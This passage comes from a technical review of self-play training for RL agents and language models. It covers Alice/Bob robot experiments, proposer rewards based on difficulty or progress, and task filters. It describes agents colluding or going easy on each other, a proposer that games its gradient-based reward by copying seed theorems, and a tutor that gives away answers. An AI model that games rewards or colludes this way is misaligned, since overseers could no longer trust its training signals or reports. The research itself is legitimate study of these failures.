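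The corrective training credits each role separately, so it can change how an agent reviews work without pushing how it solves tasks in the same direction. Trained agents rejected work more often and received an average of 8.2 contradicted rejections each over ten episodes. They faced 164 contradictions in total, compared with 50 for untrained agents, but relied more on the evidence the rules required and less on earlier rewards.

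These agents gradually began to collude during a long interaction in which they could refer to past rewards. Absolute Zero's solver sees only the current task, so it has no such history. A self-play system that showed both roles a running record of their rewards would be closer to the conditions in *PROVE*, and copies could come to go easy on each other without relying on cross terms in the update.

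## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

The early experiments gave Alice and Bob separate networks and rewarded Alice when Bob struggled, not when he succeeded. They are therefore weak evidence on whether copies of the same agent go easy on each other. They are better evidence on whether a proposer whose reward is opposed to the solver's will set useful tasks at all.

### Alice and Bob in small worlds

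Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested whether practice on Alice's tasks helped Bob with a target task chosen by the researchers. In most experiments, they mixed self-play with episodes of the target task and counted only the target-task episodes when comparing methods. They ran each experiment ten times from different random starting points.

Their simplest world was the 25-position hallway, where an agent could step left, step right or stop. Alice walked somewhere, and Bob had to return to where she had started. The test gave Bob a random start and a random destination. This is almost the same job, so here Bob trained on self-play alone. The researchers compared him with three alternatives:

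- An agent trained on the test task by ordinary policy gradient.
- The same agent with a bonus for visiting positions it had seldom visited before.
- A Bob whose Alice moved left or right at random until her time ran out.

The random Alice helped at first, then held Bob back. A random walk of 30 steps typically ends only about five positions from its start, so Bob never practised long trips. The trained Alice also began with easy tasks, because her policy was random at first, but she set longer ones as Bob improved. With her, Bob learned much faster than the agent with ordinary policy gradient and became about as good as the one with the exploration bonus.

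The next world was a maze with a light switch, a key switch that opens a door, and a flag behind the door. The agent starts the target task in the dark, when it can see only the light switch. It must turn on the light, open the door and walk through to the flag. Bob learned the task much faster with self-play than by training on the target task alone or with a random Alice.

In one training run that the researchers examined closely, Alice at first touched no objects, then used one per task, and later two and three. She also took longer before handing over to Bob. The time-based reward would explain this pattern, because a one-object task earns Alice nothing once Bob can do it as fast as she can. The random Alice never used more than one object.

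The random-Alice control shows that a trained opponent is better than an untrained one, but not that the opponent's reward has to depend on Bob's difficulties. An Alice rewarded for Bob's progress, or for reaching new places, might have done as well.

Alice's reward also does not depend on the target task, so her tasks can teach Bob the wrong behavior. The researchers varied how often the light was off at the start of self-play. When it was off only 30% of the time, Bob did well if he had to undo Alice's actions and poorly if he had to repeat them, although Alice's reward formula was the same in both versions. With the light usually on, Alice could turn it off. Undoing that gave Bob practice at turning it on, which the target task required, while repeating it taught him to turn it off.

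In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to leave a valley, and it earns a reward only if it gets out. Policy gradient alone couldn't solve the task. When self-play made up 1% of training, the agent did about as well as with two specialised exploration methods, VIME and SimHash.

Alice's incentives were closest to the target task in the experiment with StarCraft, a strategy game. In the target task, the agent controlled a small base with no enemies and had a little over three minutes to build marines, earning a point for each. It first had to mine minerals and construct a barracks. In self-play, Bob had to finish with at least as many minerals and units of every type as Alice. Alice could make this harder by building more, which was also good practice for the target task. Self-play greatly sped up learning, and the agent finished with more marines than one trained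 with an exploration bonus.

The swimming worm had to collect apples and avoid bombs, neither of which appeared in self-play. With self-play, it started earning rewards sooner than with VIME or SimHash, and finished at about the same level as with SimHash. But Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction in this experiment, so his better score on the target task doesn't show that she had taught him a wide range of skills.

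The comparisons do not count self-play steps, although in one version of the swimming experiment these made up three-quarters of each training batch. The results show that self-play can reduce the practice needed on the target task, but they do not always show that it reduces the total amount of practice.

### When Alice's reward disappears

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested the method in a G-shaped maze, where it did much worse. Alice started at a fixed goal and moved away from it, and Bob had to get back from wherever she stopped. At first he learned faster than an agent that trained from random starting points, but then he stopped improving. He learned to reach the goal from at most 40% of the starting points in the maze.

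Florensa and colleagues partly blame Alice's time-based reward, which can't fall below zero. Suppose Alice has learned to stop ten steps from the goal, just outside the area from which Bob can return. He runs out of time, and she earns a large reward. If he then learns to get back in eight steps, her reward for that spot drops to zero, the same as for all the nearby spots he has mastered. Her attempts now all score the same, so policy gradient has nothing to reinforce. Spots further out would still earn her a reward, but nothing in her recent experience leads her there.

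The researchers demonstrated this with an artificial Bob, who could return from anywhere within a certain radius of the goal. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled just outside that radius. When the researchers then enlarged the radius, she stayed where she was and earned no reward.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that such a jump is unlikely in practice. (Their footnote cites a companion paper from the same group, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose published version refers readers to the maze study for the analysis.)

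The reply is a fair criticism of the demonstration, because the researchers created the jump in Bob's ability themselves. It is weaker against the maze experiment, where Bob learned through ordinary training. The jump also does not have to be large. Alice earns the most by stopping just outside Bob's range, so if all her stopping points are close together, a small improvement by Bob can bring all of them within his range.

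Alice's policy in the maze drew each movement from a single bell curve, so it tended to settle on one direction. This probably kept her stopping points close together, independently of her reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues divided continuous movements into separate options, which allows a policy to keep several directions likely, though their worm still came to prefer one. The maze experiment combined the narrow policy with the vanishing reward, so it can't show how much of the failure each caused. The vanishing reward looks like a real problem, but it doesn't always stop Alice from finding harder tasks, since she succeeded in the hallway and the light-and-key maze.

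The failure also shows that Alice can earn a reward of zero even if Bob isn't fast on every task. In the argument that Bob ends up as fast as possible, Alice earns nothing because he is fast on every task. In the maze, she could earn nothing merely because he was fast on the tasks she happened to try. A harder task would have given her a higher reward, but training didn't find it.

The companion paper tested self-play on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to any chosen point, either in an open square or in a U-shaped maze. Self-play did better than random goals but worse than the paper's own method, Goal GAN. Goal GAN trains a generator to propose goals that the robot reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, with no extra reward for failure. Florensa and colleagues note that their graphs make self-play look better than it was, because the graphs omit Alice's practice, which took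 as many attempts as Bob's.

### A robot arm with five goals per game

Plappert and colleagues trained Bob only on Alice's goals, never on the tasks they later used to test him. In the smaller experiments, Alice had 100 steps to rearrange one or two blocks with the simulated arm, and Bob had up to 200 steps per block to reproduce the result.

Setting up to five goals per episode lets Alice build on her earlier goals, for example by adding a block to a stack. Bob's network has a memory, so he can use what he learns about the objects in one turn during the next. With only one goal per episode, he learned much more slowly and less steadily. In 20% of games, Alice or Bob played against a past version of the other to keep training stable and prevent forgetting.

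The researchers also matched Alices and Bobs from different stages of training and recorded how often Bob succeeded. In the two-block version, a given Bob succeeded less often on goals set by Alices with more training, and Bobs with more training succeeded more often on a given Alice's goals.

This payoff matrix is useful evidence on whether Alice goes easy on Bob. During ordinary training, a steady success rate could mean that both agents are improving or that neither is. Comparing different Alices against the same Bob removes this ambiguity. An early Bob did worse against later Alices, whereas he would have done better if Alice had drifted towards easier goals. The matrix can't show whether she set the hardest goals she could, because it compares her only with other versions of herself. It also provides no evidence about networks with shared weights.

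The tests for Bob, called holdout tasks, included four with blocks: pushing them into place, flipping them to match lettered faces, lifting one into the air, and stacking two. Bob learned all four, while an agent trained directly on a mixture of the same tasks learned none.

The researchers then designed three curricula by hand. One gradually moved the goals further away, and the agent learned only to push and flip a single block. Another gradually introduced more lifting and stacking, and the agent learned nothing. The third combined the two, and the agent still didn't learn to lift or stack. The researchers say they put considerable effort into improving these curricula.

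Bob could copy Alice's solutions, while the agents with hand-designed curricula had no solutions to copy. Bob's advantage over them therefore doesn't by itself show that Alice was better than people at choosing goals.

A larger experiment used camera images, up to ten varied objects, and 256 graphics processors per policy instead of one. The holdout tasks included laying a table, standing dominoes in a curve and assembling a tangram puzzle. Bob did reasonably well on many of them but had difficulty trapping balls, building a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks.

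### Learning from Alice's demonstrations

Every goal Alice sets comes with a record of how she reached it. When Bob fails a goal, the system adds that goal to Alice's record, as if she had been aiming for it all along, and trains Bob to imitate her actions. This is behavioural cloning. Bob's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bob}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}},$$

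where the first term comes from his own rewards and the second falls as Alice's actions become more likely under his policy. To avoid sudden changes, the second term stops rewarding an increase once an action is 20% more likely than it was when the system collected the data.

The system ignores Alice's actions on goals that Bob achieved. She may have reached those goals by accident or by a clumsy route, so copying her could make him worse. When the researchers included these demonstrations, Bob's learning on the flipping task became noticeably less stable. Without the limit on sudden changes, he learned lifting and stacking slightly more slowly.

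Removing cloning altogether had a far larger effect, leaving Bob unable to solve any of the holdout tasks. The rewards may explain this. An untrained arm rarely gets an object to a target in the air, so Bob seldom earns a point for such goals. Alice earns the same for any valid goal he fails, whether it is just beyond his ability or far beyond it. If he fails everything, her reward gives her no incentive to choose goals he could soon learn.

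Cloning gives Bob something to learn from even when he never succeeds. In one case, Alice built a tower and kept it balanced with a joint of the arm. Bob would have struggled to discover this alone, but with cloning he eventually learned to solve such goals.

Alice earned points when Bob failed and received no reward for teaching him. The training code used her actions as demonstrations to help him learn, so his progress is not evidence that she had an incentive to help him. If she had received credit for the long-term effects of her demonstrations, she might even have learned to give ones he couldn't copy, because a goal he has mastered no longer earns her the 5 points for his failure.

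Chen and colleagues adapted the robot scheme to language models, but their proposer writes only a question, with no worked solution for the solver to imitate. A pretrained language model may not need one, since it can solve many problems before self-play begins. But the robot arm learned with demonstrations, so its success is not evidence that opposed rewards would be enough without them.

In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used self-play with cloning, to teach a simulated robot arm a set of basic movements. They then trained a second network to combine these movements for new tasks, and tested two of the tasks on a real arm. They consider cloning very important for getting the robot to interact with objects properly, but they don't test different rewards for Alice.

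### Comparing different rewards

Plappert and colleagues tested a different reward for Alice, replacing her points for Bob's failure with the earlier time-based reward, at 0.01 per extra step. Bob performed about equally well. Both rewards favour tasks that Bob finds difficult, so the test shows only that the exact form of a reward opposed to Bob's made little difference when he could copy Alice's solutions. Alice's turns normally lasted a fixed number of steps. If they did in this test, her own time never varied, so the time-based reward no longer encouraged her to set short tasks.

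Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, made a larger change by training two students and two goal-setters. Each goal-setter was "friendly" to one student and, like PAIRED's designer, was rewarded with that student's score minus the other's. The goal-setters' rewards therefore added up to zero, and each student had one goal-setter that gained from its success and another that gained from its failure.

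The researchers tested the students on unfamiliar goals in five simulated worlds, with tasks such as walking and tossing a ball. Their method generally matched or beat the alternatives. Self-play with cloning did poorly. The researchers' explanation is that Alice can set only goals she can reach, so early training produces many simple, repetitive tasks. The new goal-setters name a position without having to reach it themselves. The methods therefore differ in both the reward and the way goals are set, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

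When Du and colleagues kept the difference in scores as the reward but removed the other parts of their method, performance suffered even with two goal-setters, which suggests that the reward was not enough. At the start of training, both students fail almost everything, so nearly every goal gives a goal-setter zero reward. The goal-setters also needed a bonus for variety and a memory of past goals, with updated estimates of how well each student would now do. The memory also helped with forgetting. If one student forgot how to reach a goal, the gap in scores widened, and the goal-setter rewarded when the other student did better could increase its reward by setting that goal again.

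A teacher rewarded with the negative of the student's score has no incentive to revisit old tasks until the student has forgotten them. The most relevant recent experiment, *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), used this reward in grid mazes and two Minecraft-like worlds, CRAFT and Crafter. It compared the teacher with two other automatic methods: TSCL, which favours tasks on which the student's score is changing fastest, and EXP3, a general algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. The table shows the student's success rates.

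| World and difficulty | Opposed teacher | TSCL | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes, easy | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Grid mazes, hard | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CRAFT, easy | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| CRAFT, hard | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Crafter, easy | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Crafter, hard | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The opposed teacher's students did best on hard tasks in all three worlds, though their lead in the grid mazes was small. In two of the worlds, they did slightly worse on easy tasks, as might be expected when the teacher is rewarded for choosing tasks the student fails.

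But the system combined the opposed reward with two safeguards. The student first practised every task without the teacher, because at the start neither had any useful information about difficulty. The system also gave every task a minimum probability of being chosen, so that the teacher couldn't abandon tasks the student had mastered. The three methods differ in how they learn as well as in what they favour, so the experiment shows that an opposed reward can work well with these safeguards, but not that the reward itself made the difference.

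## Experiments that change what the proposer is paid for

The clearest way to test a reward is to change only the reward and keep the rest of the training loop the same. The robot experiments rarely did this, because a new reward usually came with a new way of setting goals. Researchers working with language models have come closer. Some changed the solve rate at which the proposer's reward is highest, and others replaced the difficulty reward with a progress reward.

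### Moving the target solve rate

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, took Absolute Zero's code and gave the proposer R-Zero's reward, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the change moves the success probability at which the proposer's expected reward is highest from 0.26 to 0.5.

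Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper's text doesn't give the model size or the number of runs, so this could be noise, but nothing suggests a gain. Chae and colleagues infer that R-Zero's success with the same formula must come from other parts of that system. The theory is another reason not to expect much, because the case for a target solve rate of one half comes from GRPO, and Absolute Zero uses a different baseline. Even under GRPO, a task with a solve rate of 0.26 gives a learning signal only about 12% weaker than one at 0.5.

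The same paper has some evidence on whether a proposer that shares weights with its solver drifts towards easy tasks. Chae and colleagues collected 800 questions from different stages of ordinary Absolute Zero training and had the trained and untrained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answer each question eight times. Questions from later stages were harder, which is the opposite of what a drift towards easy tasks would produce.

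### A higher target when nobody checks the answers

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher target, a solve rate of 0.7. One model both writes and answers mathematics problems, starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?" As in R-Zero, the solve rate is the fraction of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. One part of the proposer's reward is 1 at a solve rate of 0.7, falls linearly to a small value at 0.5 and 0.9, and is zero outside that range. The proposer also gets more reward for problems that need longer solutions and for problems unlike earlier ones.

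Both roles' rewards rise with the share of the solver's answers that agree, until that share reaches 0.7. With eight attempts, and counting only the solve-rate part of the proposer's reward, the two roles' combined reward peaks at about 1.53 when six answers agree and falls to 1 when all eight do. The solver could therefore raise the combined reward by deliberately getting two answers wrong, but training doesn't reinforce this because it scores each role separately.

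Kwan and colleagues tested the target by lowering the bottom of the range, which also moved the peak. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with three random seeds. They also had GPT-5 answer 300 problems from each version, and counted a problem as valid if GPT-5's most common answer matched the system's answer.

| Solve rates that earn a reward | Peak | Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests | Valid problems | GPT-5's solve rate |
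|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 29.57% | 70.82% | 89.82% |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 27.81% | 52.32% | 81.38% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 25.97% | 42.31% | 78.31% |

The untrained model scored 25.58%, so moving the peak to one half removed nearly all the benefit of training. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a target of one half did about as well as a much harder one, probably because the two systems check answers differently. Absolute Zero's interpreter supplies the right answer however hard the task is. When a system relies on a majority vote, a low solve rate can mean that the problem is hard or that it makes no sense, and the proposer earns the same reward either way. Moving the peak also changes which problems the solver trains on, because OpenSIR selects those with the highest scores.

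With a high target, the proposer also got little reward for valid problems on geometric series, although the solver needed the practice. The model was bad at calculating powers, so its answers to these problems seldom agreed with each other.

A proposer that aims for a solve rate of 0.7 is going easy by the definition used here, since it could set harder tasks and the solver earns more reward because it doesn't. This target was deliberate, and the tasks still got harder over training. The model in training solved about 70% of them throughout, while the untrained model's solve rate on the same problems rose from 0.48 to 0.58 by step 80, then fell to 0.32 by step 200. The proposer first learned to write more manageable problems, then raised the difficulty as the solver improved.

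Removing the reward for unfamiliar problems did almost as much damage as moving the peak to one half. Average accuracy in mathematics fell from 29.57% to 26.84%, and the number of distinct concepts in the problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. A reward for difficulty alone does not encourage the proposer to generate new kinds of task.

### Paying for improvement

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a progress reward, using a system called SOAR. The proposer and solver start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and have separate weights. The aim is to improve the solver on competition problems that the original model failed to solve in 128 attempts. Training directly on these problems achieves little because almost every attempt fails.

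Each step of the proposer's training works as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 problems with answers, without seeing any of the hard problems. The system divides them into four groups of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver practise on each group for ten short training steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard problems, which serve as a reference set.
4. Every problem in a group earns the proposer the same reward, which is the average gain in accuracy on the reference set.

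If θ stands for the solver's weights before practice, θ′ for its weights after practising on group *X*, and *Q* for the reference problems, the reward is

$$R(X) = \text{Acc}(\theta', Q) - \text{Acc}(\theta, Q),$$

averaged over the four copies.

The system then discards the copies, so the proposer has little chance to earn reward by making the solver forget and relearn. But if the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, the system keeps one practised copy as the new starting solver. With 64 reference problems, a gain of 0.01 is less than one extra correct answer, so the proposer learns from a weak signal.

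This reward needs no special rule for impossible tasks, because the solver learns almost nothing from them. The proposer also gets no reward just because the solver fails.

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues ran the same loop with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. They trained four proposers with the progress reward on each of two problem collections, MATH and HARP, and three with the difficulty reward. They then took 128 problems from each trained proposer and trained fresh solvers on these and the hard problems. The table gives the share of unseen hard problems that a solver answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs.

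| Training material | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6% | 8.2 ± 1.0% |
| With problems from the difficulty-rewarded proposers | 14.1 ± 7.5% | 9.6 ± 2.1% |
| With problems from the progress-rewarded proposers | 19.1 ± 3.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| With the 6,750 problems of the official MATH training set | 22.0 ± 2.4% | 16.2 ± 0.4% |

The progress reward did better on average in both collections. Some proposers trained with the difficulty reward wrote very effective problems, but one of the three wrote problems that led to little or no improvement on any test, which pulled that reward's average down. Three runs are too few to show how often this would happen.

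The difference in variety was much clearer. Sundaram and colleagues measured it with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. The untrained model's problems scored 34.9, those from progress-rewarded proposers between 32.0 and 34.7, and those from difficulty-rewarded proposers only 10.8. The difficulty reward averages 64 separate scores, so 64 versions of one problem receive the same reward as 64 different problems with the same solve rate. The progress reward instead scores the group as a whole, and a solver probably learns less from 64 versions of the same problem.

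Correct answers turned out to matter less. Proposers had to answer their own problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, found that 55.5% of the answers from difficulty-rewarded proposers were right, compared with 36.5% from progress-rewarded ones. The solver still learned more from the progress-rewarded proposers' problems, and somewhat more of those problems were well posed (70.0% against 63.5%).

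The difficulty reward used as the control favoured very hard tasks more than Absolute Zero's usual reward does, because Sundaram and colleagues estimated each solve rate from 32 attempts. Such tasks teach the solver less, so the control might have done better with eight attempts per task.

When Sundaram and colleagues tested a trained proposer on the hard MATH problems, it did no better at solving them than the original model. This doesn't matter when the proposer and solver have separate weights, but it is evidence against much spillover between the roles in a shared network.

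SOAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. One run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a proposer with 3 billion parameters.

### Estimating improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* replaces the practice runs with a calculation. Let *L*<sub>ref</sub>(θ) be the solver's loss on a set of reference solutions, which is low when the solver gives those solutions a high probability. Let *g*<sub>ref</sub> be the gradient of this loss, and let *g* be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. If the solver took one small step of size η to reduce its loss on the task, its weights would become θ − η*g*. The value of the task is how far this step lowers the reference loss:

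$$U = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g).$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The error is of order η², so a task helps if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the reference gradient and does harm if it points the other way. Comparing the two gradients shows which is the case without training a solver on the task.

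The dot product also grows with the length of *g*, so a task can score highly just because its gradient is large. CompassPlay divides by both lengths and pays the proposer the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

Suppose a solver has only two weights, θ = (3, 4), and its reference loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). The loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). The table compares three tasks for a step size of 0.1.

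| Task gradient | Estimated fall in reference loss | Actual fall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.495 | 1.0 |
| (10, 0) | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.6 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |

The task with gradient (10, 0) lowers the loss most, because its step is ten times as long as that of (0.6, 0.8). The cosine ranks (0.6, 0.8) first because it measures improvement per unit of distance, so it gives the right ranking only if every task moves the solver equally far. The gradient (−4, 3) is at right angles to the reference, so its effect is zero under the approximation, but the real step raises the loss slightly.

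In one pair of runs, the cosine beat the dot product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics, although the dot product had led on mathematics for much of the training. The calculation is also a proxy because it treats the solver as if it imitated a correct solution, while the real solver learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. *CompassPlay* also tried gradients of the reinforcement-learning objective, which match the real training more closely. They gave worse results in single runs, and using them for both task and reference increased compute from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

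The proposer receives the cosine as its reward only for tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. Within that range, the solve rate has no direct effect on the proposer's reward. If two such tasks have the same cosine, the solver gets more reward on the easier one but the proposer gets the same for both, so their conflict over difficulty largely disappears.

### CompassPlay against difficulty and SOAR

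In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with shared weights and changed only the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero's loop. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with model solutions, which the proposer never saw. All the training tasks were still about code. Each reward had three runs of 200 steps.

| Test | Difficulty reward | CompassPlay | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
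| Coding, last quarter of training | 56.91 ± 0.72% | 58.41 ± 0.18% | 1.50 |
| Mathematics, last quarter of training | 47.72 ± 1.07% | 50.37 ± 2.87% | 2.65 |
| Coding, after 69 GPU-hours | 56.90% | 57.86% | 0.96 |
| Mathematics, after 69 GPU-hours | 48.10% | 48.77% | 0.67 |

CompassPlay did better on all eight tests behind these averages. The coding result is more convincing than the mathematics result, even though its lead is smaller, because the coding runs agreed closely. In mathematics, the lead is smaller than the standard deviation of CompassPlay's runs. The mathematics comparison is also uneven, since CompassPlay's proposer received a signal from 32 mathematics problems and the difficulty-rewarded proposer received none.

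Computing the gradients lengthens each step from 163 seconds to about 222. For the same GPU time, the alignment reward's lead shrinks to less than a point on both kinds of test. The difficulty reward was still ahead on both after 40 GPU-hours, so the alignment reward helps only late in training, if at all.

The comparison with SOAR looks far more lopsided. SOAR had no public code, so the CompassPlay researchers rebuilt it on Absolute Zero's loop and ran it once, for 20 steps. That run used 109 GPU-hours, while a full 200-step CompassPlay run averaged 95, so each SOAR step used more than ten times as many GPU-hours as a CompassPlay step. Each SOAR step needed 16 practice runs and produced two to four distinct reward values for 256 tasks, whereas CompassPlay scores each eligible task separately.

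The rebuilt SOAR finished at 42.15% on coding and 33.16% on mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.63% and 40.54%. These results are weak evidence about progress rewards in general, because the rebuilt version differed from the original in five ways, including a different learning algorithm for the practice runs, and it stopped after a tenth of the steps that Sundaram and colleagues allowed. The compute figures are more reliable, because the practice runs are part of SOAR's design.

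### A proposer that copies

When the proposer is no longer rewarded for the solver's failures, other shortcuts begin to raise its reward. *CompassPlay* found one in its theorem-proving experiment, which adapted the training loop of *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). The proposer and solver were separate 7-billion-parameter models. The proposer was given a theorem the solver had already proved, called the seed, and had to write a new theorem based on it. There was no outside reference set, so the system instead used the gradient of the solver's loss on its own proof of the seed.

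The proposer can match that gradient most easily by copying the seed. If the seed states that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers, then *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* has nearly the same proof, so its gradient points in nearly the same direction. The researchers counted a theorem as a copy if its overlap with the seed was above 0.8, where overlap is the number of distinct tokens (pieces of text) that appear in both statements divided by the number that appear in at least one. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were copies. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% were exact copies apart from names and spacing.

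With the difficulty reward, the copy rate was below 1% by iteration 40. A copied seed is a poor choice under that reward, because the solver has already proved it and may well do so again. Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails can push it towards impossible tasks, but here that reward kept it from repeating old ones.

The choice of reference is partly at fault, because lowering the loss on a proof the solver has already found doesn't help it prove anything new. The loop from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* also trains the solver only on problems it solves in at most half its attempts. CompassPlay's proposer can earn a reward for tasks solved more often than that, depending on the other solve rates in the batch, so some copies could have earned the proposer a reward without being used to train the solver.

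To remedy this, the researchers multiplied the cosine by one minus the overlap with the seed. A copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.9 then receives a reward of 0.1, while a more original theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 receives 0.35. The copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150. A proposer might still evade this rule by renaming every variable, which would reduce the measured overlap. But exact copies with new names made up only 1.0% of eligible theorems when the researchers checked at iteration 40.

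| Proposer's reward | Copy rate at iteration 115 | Average lead over the difficulty reward, in theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.2% | 3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | 13.6 |

By iteration 150, the combined reward had led to proofs of 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, and the difficulty reward to 2,010. The run with the combined reward passed 2,010 after 40% fewer GPU-hours, but progress was so slow by then that proving a few more theorems took many hours. Each reward was tested in a single run, and even the largest lead was less than 1% of the target theorems. Copying did surprisingly little visible harm, probably because the solver was also attempting the unsolved target theorems.

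Copying the seed probably counts as going easy on the solver, because the proposer sets an easier task than it could, and the solver should get more reward on a theorem it has proved before than on an unfamiliar one. But the proposer copies because doing so raises its own reward. It has separate weights, receives no share of the solver's reward, and would copy just as much if copying lowered that reward.

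Proposers also copy examples when their rewards aren't based on gradients. In early trials of SOAR, proposers that saw example problems often copied them, so Sundaram and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. The coding version of CompassPlay likewise doesn't show the proposer its reference problems, and it needs no novelty factor.

### A tutor that tells the answer

A second shortcut appears when a model earns its reward by helping another through conversation. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models as mathematics tutors. The student was a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which made real mistakes but never updated its weights. It could learn only in the sense that the conversation stayed in its prompt. The tutor doesn't choose the problems, so this isn't self-play, but its reward is a progress reward. If the student's success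 rate is *p*<sub>pre</sub> before the lesson and *p*<sub>post</sub> after it, a tutor whose student improves earns

$$\frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}},$$

with a reduction for using too many words. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth 0.25, because the student has made a quarter of the improvement available to it.

The tutor's incentives then depend on how the student is tested. An earlier system tested the student on the problem it had just discussed with the tutor, with the tutor's words still visible. The tutor could raise the student's success rate to nearly 1 by stating the answer, so the designers had to add a penalty to discourage this.

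Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the student gets a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and sees a placeholder instead of anything the tutor said. The student can use only what it wrote itself during the lesson. The tutor can no longer raise the reward by stating the answer to the original problem.

Tutors still gave away solutions under this reward. In an experiment with 4-billion-parameter models, a tutor trained on this reward alone gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The full method adds a fixed penalty if the tutor says anything incorrect or gives away the solution. With this penalty, the rate was 31%. The learning gains were almost identical, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. Each version was run only once,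 so the exact rates are uncertain.

The choice of test problem mattered even with the penalty in place. When the researchers tested the student on the original problem but kept the hidden words and the conditions, the tutor gave away 47% of solutions. The student can restate an answer during the lesson, and the placeholder doesn't hide the student's own words.

Telling the student the answer isn't going easy by the definition used here, because the tutor sets no tasks and the frozen student earns no reward. If the student were rewarded with its test score, telling would count as going easy under the older test, where it makes the problem trivial and raises both scores, but not under the new one, where it raises neither. SOAR blocks the equivalent shortcut by never showing the proposer the reference problems, so the proposer can't give the solver the answers to those problems as practice.

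Even with a better test, training rewards only what the test can measure. After training, the 27-billion-parameter tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%, but it stopped asking them to work independently. Macina and colleagues attribute the second change to the length of the lesson, because the benefits of independent practice appear over several problems and the tutor is rewarded after one.

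## Experiments with task filters, frozen proposers and long runs

In experiments with language models, some proposers settled on tasks that were too easy, and others on tasks that the solver never got right. In one of the longest runs, the tasks became hard but taught the solver little, and the difficulty reward did not discourage this. The outcome seems to have depended less on the exact reward formula than on the rest of the system, especially the task filter, the proposer's prompt and whether the proposer kept learning.

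### Turning the task filter off

*Survive or Collapse* tested how much the task filter matters, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, as both proposer and solver. It used Absolute Zero's tasks, in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program. The filter lets a program into the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, anything in the right format enters the pool.

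The researchers also varied whether each role's reward used the real output:

- The solver earned its reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer that *k* of the 16 attempts gave earned *k*/16, whether it was right or wrong.
- The proposer always earned the solver's failure rate over eight attempts. An attempt failed if it missed Python's output in some runs, or if it missed the output that the proposer itself had claimed in others.

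The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations of these choices. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. The last column comes from a second experiment in a much simpler language.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
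| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
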